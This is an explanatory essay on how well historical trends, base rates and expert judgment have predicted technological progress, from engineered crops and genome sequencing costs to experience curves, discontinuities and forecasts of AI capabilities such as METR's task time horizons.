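Farmers took up engineered crops quickly where governments allowed them. They planted about 1.7 million hectares in 1996 and now plant around 200 million, mostly soybeans, maize, cotton and canola that tolerate weedkillers or resist insects. Other promised crops did much worse. In 2000 supporters expected golden rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, to reach poor farmers within a few years. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Wheat and maize that make all their own nitrogen fertiliser, a popular hope of the 1970s, still do not exist.

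In 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold crops that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to it. The historical record supported them, since farmers had used glyphosate for more than twenty years with almost no sign of resistance. But farmers had mostly sprayed it before planting or away from their crops. The new crops let them spray whole fields repeatedly during the growing season, which gave resistant weeds a large advantage. More than 50 weed species now have resistant populations. The old record was accurate, but it came from a time when weeds faced much less pressure to evolve resistance.

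### A patient in 2010

In a lecture published in 1999, Francis Collins, who led the US part of the Human Genome Project, described an imaginary visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, takes genetic tests and learns that he has 2.5 times the usual risk of heart disease, four times the usual risk of colon cancer and six times the usual risk of lung cancer, but a reduced risk of Alzheimer's disease. His doctor prescribes a drug suited to his genes, and the lung cancer result helps persuade John to stop smoking.

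By 2010 John could have bought a test that listed his disease risks, as Collins had predicted, but it would have been less informative than Collins expected. Researchers found that most common diseases depend on very many genetic variants, and that a typical common variant raises the risk by perhaps 10 to 50%, not sixfold. Collins acknowledged in 2010 that the effects on everyday medicine had so far been modest. The results also don't seem to change behaviour much. A 2016 review of trials found that telling people their genetic risks had no significant effect on smoking, diet or exercise.

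Collins had reasoned partly from diseases such as cystic fibrosis, in which mutations in a single gene cause the disease. Researchers had found many such genes by 1999 because large effects are the easiest to detect. Those genes were therefore a poor sample for predicting the genetics of heart disease or common cancers.

### Cheaper sequencing without faster cures

Forecasts about the cost of sequencing DNA (reading the order of its chemical units) had much better data. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has records of its sequencing centres' spending from 2001 on. In 2004, when sequencing a human genome cost about $18.5 million, the institute set goals of cutting the cost to $100,000 within five years and $1,000 within ten.

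| Cost per genome | Date if the 2001–04 trend had continued | NHGRI's goal | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2014 | 2009 | 2009 |
| $1,000 | 2023 | 2014 | About 2019 |

The $100,000 goal was much more accurate than the trend, but for $1,000, the goal was about five years too early and the trend was about four years too late. The goals were partly self-altering forecasts, since NHGRI paid researchers to develop the machines needed to meet them.

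The cost of sequencing a genome fell steadily until October 2007, when it was $7.1 million. It then dropped sharply as the centres replaced machines that read a limited number of DNA fragments at a time with new ones that read millions. Anyone who had extended the trend since 2001 would have expected a genome to cost about $1.3 million in October 2011, but it cost $7,700. The recorded drop is a little steeper than the technical progress, because companies had been selling the new machines for two or three years before the centres fully switched.

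A forecaster who then extended the new trend for another four years would have been wrong in the other direction, predicting a cost of about $8 by October 2015 when it was actually about $1,250. By May 2022 it was $525. In 2025 one manufacturer advertised sequencing a genome for $80, though that price leaves out some costs that NHGRI includes.

Cures advanced much more slowly than sequencing, because reading DNA is only one of the steps needed to develop them. Researchers also have to work out which variants cause a disease, find a way to counteract them and show in trials that the treatment is safe and effective. Scientists identified the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, but the first drug to correct the effects of some of its mutations came in 2012, and one that helps most patients came in 2019. Drug development also became more expensive overall. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs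 per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved about every nine years.

A 2024 analysis found that drugs whose targets were supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely as other drugs to get from human trials to approval. Genetic information also brought benefits quickly where people needed little beyond the sequence itself, as in diagnosing rare diseases, screening pregnancies and tracking new variants of the coronavirus. A forecaster in 2004 could have distinguished these uses from slower ones by asking what each required besides a cheap genome.

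### Asilomar at fifty

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the anniversary. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that they reached no single conclusion and published 27 "entreaties", each backed by at least a tenth of those attending. The entreaties covered subjects from biological weapons to the use of AI in biotechnology.

Cobb, who attended, thinks that some of the most important omissions in 1975 concerned people's intentions. The first conference did not discuss biological weapons, which a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with. But the Soviet Union had begun a large secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation were involved in it. The participants also barely discussed money. Yi notes that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Economic self-interest was therefore already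 present, which weakens Berg's argument that the Asilomar approach would fail today partly because such interest now complicates these debates.

Another criticism is that the thinking behind the 1975 rules largely equated containment with safety, as an organiser of the 2025 discussions on this subject writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*. That approach doesn't work for crops or microbes that people intend to release.

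Assessments of the conference as a model for governing science are more favourable, with some reservations. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees its legacy in scientists' self-regulation, not in its specific rules. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, treats it as a success and contrasts it with 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite existing rules and warnings. But the scientists of 1975 paused only some experiments for a few months, and the danger turned out to be small, so their success is weak evidence that researchers would stop for years if the danger were large. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people did such work in 1975, whereas the tools are now cheap and widely available.

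One of the newest fears is mirror life, meaning organisms built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in nature. No such organism exists, but in December 2024 dozens of scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Researchers can test parts of this forecast safely, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins. But they can't follow Rowe and Martin in making the feared organism and giving it to mice, because making it could create the danger.

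## When do measured trends predict a technology's progress?

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation more thoroughly than the other ways of forecasting technology from history, applying it to the recorded costs of dozens of products, from transistors to beer. Past trends predicted costs fairly well over a few years but much less accurately over twenty, and researchers can estimate in advance how large the errors will be. But most of these products were getting steadily cheaper while production grew, and cost records contain no information about how people will use a product.

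### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any cost that falls exponentially with time. The formula is *C* = *C*₀·e^(−*kt*), where *C*₀ is the initial cost, *t* is the time in years and *k* is the rate of decline.

The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright had described a different pattern in 1936. According to Phenomenal World (2023), he plotted the labour cost of a model of aeroplane against the total number built, and found that the cost fell by the same percentage each time that total doubled. Wright's law, the formula behind the experience curve, gives the cost as *C* = *a*·*x*^(−*b*), where *x* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how quickly the cost falls. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by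 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*).

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that *b* is 0.38 for solar panels, a learning rate of 23%. If panels cost $1.00 a watt when manufacturers have made 100 gigawatts of them, then after three doublings, at 800 gigawatts, they would cost 1.00 × 8^(−0.38), or $0.45 a watt.

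In the same data, solar prices fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production grew by about 37% a year. At that pace, cumulative production doubles three times in six and a half years, and Moore's law then gives the same price as Wright's law, $0.45. Sahal explained in 1979 that the two laws give the same forecast if cumulative production grows exponentially. Their forecasts differ when growth speeds up or slows down. If the three doublings took 13 years, Wright's law would still give $0.45, but Moore's law would give $0.21.

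A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology needs to know which law is right. Subsidies make the technology cheaper sooner if production brings costs down, but the government could wait if costs fall with time anyway. The correlation between cost and production doesn't show which is true, because falling prices also increase sales. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite a study of the Second World War indicating that higher demand did lower prices. Even there, the two laws had about the same predictive power, and they consider the choice between the laws an open question.

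### Forecasting from a past date

Researchers test these laws without waiting decades by hindcasting. They choose a past date, fit a formula only to data from before it, and compare the formula's forecasts with what happened next.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. This is a typical result of overfitting, in which a formula matches the noise in old data as well as the pattern. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

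In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested only Moore's law, but they also predicted how large its forecast errors should be. They modeled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the cost changes each year by the same average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using just six years of data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead.

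The errors grew with distance much as the theory predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if each year's shock were independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the following year. They chose how much carried over to match the errors, so the match in overall size isn't independent evidence for the model. The fit across distances is stronger evidence, because a single value fitted the errors at nearly all twenty. Beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this well.

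Lafond and colleagues then compared the two laws on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have had, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. Production had mostly grown exponentially, so knowing it added little. Alberth had found Wright's law far superior in a 2008 study, but Funk and Magee pointed out in 2015 that some technologies improve a great deal before anyone makes them in quantity, which Wright's law can't explain.

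### Why errors grow with distance

The random walk model shows why a 20-year forecast is so much worse than a 5-year one. Let *y* be the logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a fixed drift plus an independent random shock with variance *K*². The forecaster doesn't know the drift, so they average the last *m* yearly changes and assume that *y* will change by that average in each of the next *τ* years. The error has two sources:

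1. Nobody can foresee the next *τ* shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so these contribute *τK*².
2. The average of *m* past changes differs from the true drift, with a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats this mistake in each of the *τ* years, which multiplies the error by *τ* and its variance by *τ*². It therefore contributes *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

Past shocks cause the error in the estimated drift, and future shocks cause the rest of the forecast error. The two errors are therefore independent, and their variances add up to *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

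With *m* = 5, the part in brackets is 5 + 5 = 10 for a 5-year forecast and 20 + 80 = 100 for a 20-year one. Forecasting four times as far ahead makes the variance ten times as large and the typical error about three times as large. Most of the variance at 20 years comes from error in estimating the drift, which a longer record can reduce. The table assumes a typical yearly shock of about 10% (*K* = 0.1).

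| Yearly changes used (*m*) | Years ahead (*τ*) | *τ* + *τ*²/*m* | 95% range: multiply or divide the central forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 5 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 20 | 33 | 3.1 |

If a product costs $100 and has been getting about 10% cheaper every year, the central forecast for its price in 20 years is about $14. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the 95% range runs from $2 to $96, which barely rules out no progress. If the squared errors are twice as large as this calculation assumes, as Farmer and Lafond found, the range runs from less than $1 to more than $200. With 30 yearly changes and independent shocks, the range narrows to between $4 and $42. But a longer record only helps if the underlying rate of decline has stayed the same, and forecasters seldom know whether it has.

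Farmer and Lafond's own forecast for solar panels can now be checked. Panels cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. Their method, fitted to 33 yearly changes, gives a central forecast of $0.30 for 2023 and a 95% range of about $0.07 to $1.29. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical 2023 cost of about $0.23 in the same dollars. The central forecast was good. The cost also fell within the range, but this was a weak test because the top of the range was 18 times the bottom.

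### Trends against experts

Extrapolation has also done better than expert judgment, at least for energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. They based the models' forecasts on data from various past years and checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges included the true cost more often.

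Nearly all the forecasts, from both experts and models, were too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six technologies are not independent tests, because the same change affected them all. The researchers warn in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, an institute involved in the study, that they examined one period and a set of correlated technologies. Farmer and Lafond's long forecasts, for a much wider range of products, were slightly too optimistic, so these results don't mean that forecasters should always expect progress to be faster than the trend.

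The experts' ranges for 2030 costs were also narrower than the models' ranges. Their record up to 2019 does not justify that extra confidence.

Planners' forecasts were often less accurate than a simple trend. A review of 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios found that they had overestimated the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025). In 2026 Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from models that climate researchers use. About 85% of the solar scenarios had higher costs than the trend implied. Most of the gap disappeared after Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the scenarios' starting costs, so the modellers' main mistake seems to have been using old prices.

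Adoption of a technology often follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, August 2026) fitted such curves to 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested them by forecasting past adoption using only earlier data. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead and when adoption had reached only 5% of its final level.

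That is a strong result for technologies that mature, as all 120 of these did. But early on, a forecaster doesn't know whether a technology will mature or what its final level will be. Nuclear power's growth, for example, slowed far sooner than forecasters in the 1970s expected. Even for solar power, which is already well established, the upper end of Wagenvoort and colleagues' 90% range for electricity supplied in 2050 is 16 times the lower end.

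### Trends that flatten

A total can follow a steady trend even when its parts behave differently. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of building solar and wind farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar farms, both parts fell by about 12% a year. For wind farms, turbine costs fell by about 4% a year, but the other costs did not fall over almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines produce cheaper electricity but are harder to install.

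Suppose a wind farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt, half for turbines and half for everything else. If turbines get 4% cheaper every year and the other costs stay the same, the turbines will cost $180 after 25 years, but the total will only have fallen to $680. The total falls more slowly as turbines become a smaller share of it, and it can never drop below $500. For this reason, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power falls to about $8 by 2050. A forecaster who extrapolated only the total cost of wind power would miss this floor.

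The solar forecast also depends on continued growth. At current rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law doesn't account for that slowdown. Under Wright's law, slower growth means slower learning, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar power to cost $12–15 in 2050 instead of $8. They didn't test their global forecasts separately, because a test on two short series would have been meaningless. They relied on the earlier tests with many technologies, and report that past forecasts of renewable costs made by this method have usually fallen within their 95% ranges.

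Progress can also look smooth over decades but come in steps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For 29 measures of performance, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they followed the best products on sale and looked for years in which performance improved by more than about 26%. Of these bursts, 78% lasted a single year. They then tried to forecast the next advance for 204 measures. Adding data on competing manufacturers and the mix of products did not improve forecasts based on past advances alone.

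Some of this unevenness may come from tracking a running record. A record can't fall, so an unusual batch of products in one year can create a step followed by a flat stretch. Still, a forecaster who knows the average rate of improvement should not assume that next year will bring an average gain.

### Jumps

Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often technologies depart from their trends, which they hoped would help people judge whether AI might advance abruptly (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). They measured each discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and rises by 2 a year, it should reach 610 after five years. If an invention takes it to 800 in that time, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

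AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. The researchers found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to at least a century. In many of these cases, the earlier trend was too irregular to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier trend.

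Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, about 3,400 times its own weight. The best chemical explosives of the time were less than twice as powerful as TNT. The earlier progress came from centuries of finding better ways to release the energy in chemical bonds, so forecasters could not use it to predict how much energy the atomic nucleus held. Extending the trend in 1938 would have given a forecaster no warning of the jump, but experiments on uranium had provided one by early 1939.

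Even this jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear sign that early nuclear weapons gave more explosive power for the money, though the evidence on cost is weak. The size of a jump also depends on the trend fitted to earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve with a rising growth rate that fits the same data. A jump may also have little practical effect at first. The 1858 Atlantic telegraph cable counts as 2,085 years of progress in message speed, but it failed within weeks.

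Of the 38 trends, 12 contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. This 32% share is not a base rate, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of possible cases, many from questions on Facebook and Quora, and Discover magazine reported that the project also offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. People suggested inventions famous for being sudden. If only those 12 out of 1,000 similar trends had such a jump, the true rate would be 1.2%.

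AI Impacts says that its figure can serve at best as a loose upper limit. Even that limit may be too low, because the researchers studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. They found about one clear, large jump per trend per thousand years, which implies a 2% chance over 20 years. But that average includes long stretches of history when technology hardly changed, so it may be too low for modern technologies, even though the choice of trends pushes it up. The study does show that very large jumps have happened in several unrelated fields.

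### The technologies missing from the data

The data used to test cost trends favour technologies with smooth, lasting progress. Nagy and colleagues used whatever records they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, so a product that failed after three years could not qualify. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from published experience curves and say that the sample is probably strongly biased. Analysts have more reason to publish a curve for a product that is getting cheaper.

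Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Their results hardly changed when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but this test can't reveal a bias shared by all of them.

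This selection probably affects the direction of change more than the size of the errors. A random walk can describe a flat or rising cost as easily as a falling one, so the error formula might have worked for the 13 as well. The price of coal, for example, has fluctuated within about a factor of three for 150 years with no long-term trend. But nobody can use these datasets to estimate how often a new technology becomes cheap. Solar panels and nuclear power both came into use in the late 1950s. By 2013, panels had become about 2,300 times cheaper, while electricity from new American nuclear plants had become two or three times more expensive.

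The dates of the records may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the price of the oil and gas that many chemicals are made from. A test on the same chemicals through the 1970s might well have produced larger errors.

Finally, the tests are weak evidence about what happens to costs when demand falls, because production grew in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues note that their technologies seldom had large drops in annual production, and Lafond and colleagues used only technologies whose production was growing.

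### What a cost trend leaves out

The cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year for decades. Someone who extended that trend could have predicted that computing would become very cheap, but not that people would use it for email or online shopping. Similarly, no one could have predicted from the falling cost of DNA sequencing when cures would follow.

Social effects can also change gradually when the technology changes suddenly. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

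A technology that nobody has yet produced has no trend to extend. Engineers can still apply Wright's law to it, but they have to estimate the cost of the first unit and assume a learning rate. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) adds the formula to a method for estimating the cost of fusion power, which no commercial plant has ever supplied. The hundredth plant would cost 71% as much as the first with a learning rate of 5%, and 23% as much with a rate of 20%.

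Forecasters also have to decide which production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that reasonable choices can lead to very different forecasts even with the same learning rate. Suppose manufacturers have built 90 machines of an old design and 10 of a new one, and then build 90 more of the new one. If lessons from each design help with the other, experience grows from 100 machines to 190, and a learning rate of 20% cuts the new design's cost by 19%. If the designs have little in common, only machines of the new design count, so experience grows from 10 to 100 and the cost falls by 52%.

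Forecasters who lack data on a technology can borrow a learning rate from similar ones. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex each component was and how much builders had to adapt it to each site, rather than asking them to predict costs. They then used the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar plants that concentrate sunlight to produce heat, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

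That is encouraging, but the experts were rating technologies whose costs had already fallen, and knowing this may have influenced their answers. The method also uses a reference class instead of extending a trend in the new technology, so it works only if complexity and the need for customisation determine how fast costs fall.

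## How have history-based forecasts of AI capabilities done so far?

Forecasters have used base rates, analogies and trends to predict AI capabilities, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. Most of the ones about test scores were too low, often because the forecaster saw a fast trend and expected it to slow. Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly all cognitive work cannot be checked yet, and they depend heavily on which part of history the forecaster picks.

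### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They gave probabilities, explained them and could earn money by persuading one another, though the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

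| Measure | What it tests | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition-style mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

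A forecaster who gives an event a 9% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens, but four such events are harder to excuse. If the four were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about one chance in 32,000 of seeing them all. General improvements in language models helped with all four, so they were not independent, but even if they had been certain to happen together or not at all, the chance would have been at most 2.3%. The table is therefore good evidence of one large error about the pace of AI, rather than four separate ones.

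Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the participants were not simply sceptical of new technology. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may therefore come partly from optimism about their own subject.

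Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. That explanation doesn't fit the four AI measures. Predicting no change would have been wrong for all of them, so that rule's good average over a mixed set of questions is no reason to trust it for AI.

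Accuracy on these questions also did not help settle the tournament's main dispute. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, but participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

### Betting against the trend

Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes tournament teams' reasoning on two other AI questions. The first was how efficiently researchers would be able to train a program to classify images. Efficiency had risen 44-fold in seven years, and one team extended that pace to get 382-fold by 2024. Another thought such a rate "often very hard to sustain" and expected it to revert to the mean. The second question was how much the largest AI training run would cost. One team noted that the cost seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for the last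 few years, and another wondered whether the recent spending spree had been "just researchers showing off". The median superforecaster expected a cost of $35 million in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the 2023 cost at $60 million.

Expecting a fast trend to slow is also an argument from history, because many fast trends have slowed. That forecast would have been right for internet traffic at the end of 1996. But a forecaster who relies on this argument also needs a reason to expect the slowdown now. Some teams gave one, such as a shortage of training text. That was a better argument than reversion to the mean, even though companies found ways to keep the trend going.

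These choices can move a long-range forecast by decades. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into Epoch's model of when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch's own inputs, which extend past trends, give a median date of 2036. The experts' inputs give 2052, and the superforecasters' give 2065. The largest cause of the difference is yearly growth in spending, which Epoch put at 34–91% and the superforecasters at 6–11%, closely followed by how fast algorithms improve. The model gave a 53% chance by 2070 on the superforecasters' inputs, but when the institute asked the superforecasters directly, they gave about 4%, with the milestone defined as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous high.

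Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran an earlier series of forecasts between 2021 and 2023 on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

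### A base rate for general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no scores to extrapolate, so Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to derive a base rate in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when the field began, and had learned only how much effort researchers put in each year and that they had not yet succeeded.

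The simplest version treats each year as a trial:

1. Before research starts, the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*.
2. After *n* failed years, the chance in the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), so the chance of another failure is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*).
3. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *m* years cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).
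4. The chance of at least one success in those *m* years is therefore *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 remained until the end of 2036.

| Chance in the first year | Calculation | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16/81 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 16/379 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 16/1,079 | 1.5% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a run of successes or failures. Davidson rejected it because it implies even odds in 1956 of AGI within a year, which nobody should have expected then. He chose the range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 partly by considering reference classes. One class, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, suggests a small *N*, since fields often achieve what they set out to do. Another, developments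 that transform work and society, suggests a large *N*, since few inventions have transformed society.

The choice of reference class largely determines the forecast. If *N* is 300, the 64 years of failure only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas moving from one end of Davidson's range to the other changes the forecast sixfold. The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% if each trial is a given percentage increase in researchers' total work, and to 15% if it is an increase in computing power, because both were growing fast. Davidson combined these estimates into an overall probability of about 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

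A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, called the model "useless" because AGI research has no clear-cut first trial whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson responds to such objections that the trials don't have to be real. They are a way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. That answers the complaint about realism, but a forecaster still has to choose *N*, and Davidson agrees that the choice is highly subjective.

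Nobody can score the forecast before 2036, but we can see how the yearly version changes as time passes. With *N* at 300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. It falls because six more years have passed without AGI, even though AI improved faster in those years than ever before. Davidson intended his figures as a starting point for people to revise when they had other evidence, and there is now so much of it that the starting point should count for little.

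### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy based a forecast on an analogy with biology. She estimated how much computation it might take to train a model that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it given trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending. One of her six "anchors" was the computation that a brain does while a person grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for about 30 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, that comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution, around 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Cotra weighted the anchors by judgment and estimated a 50% chance of such a model by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040.

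Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation too differently for us to estimate a machine's needs from the brain's. He argued that the amount of computation needed depends on the algorithm, and nobody knew which algorithm would work. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's estimated computing power to predict human-level machines by around 2010. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, defended the anchors as a way to set rough bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it.

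Some of Cotra's inputs can be checked. Training runs passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2022 without producing a machine that matched people, so the brain's lifetime total was too low on its own as an estimate of the computation needed, though Cotra had given it little weight. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Hadshar quotes a range from Epoch that implies a halving every 6 to 17 months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed to a quarter, while halving every year cuts it to 1/32.

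Yudkowsky was therefore right that algorithms were the weak point, although he gave no date to score. Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR also produced the best-known trend in AI forecasting. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates horizons with a formula equivalent to *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>), where *p* is the chance of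 success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* a measure of how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour ones. Because the horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but only six models supported this. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The table shows what each rate implied for September 2026, about 19 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release.

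| Trend extended | Implied horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 5 months | 14 hours |
| Doubling every 3 months | 81 hours |

METR published an update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours, the forecast from the long trend was about six times too low, while the range forecast from the recent trend included the result.

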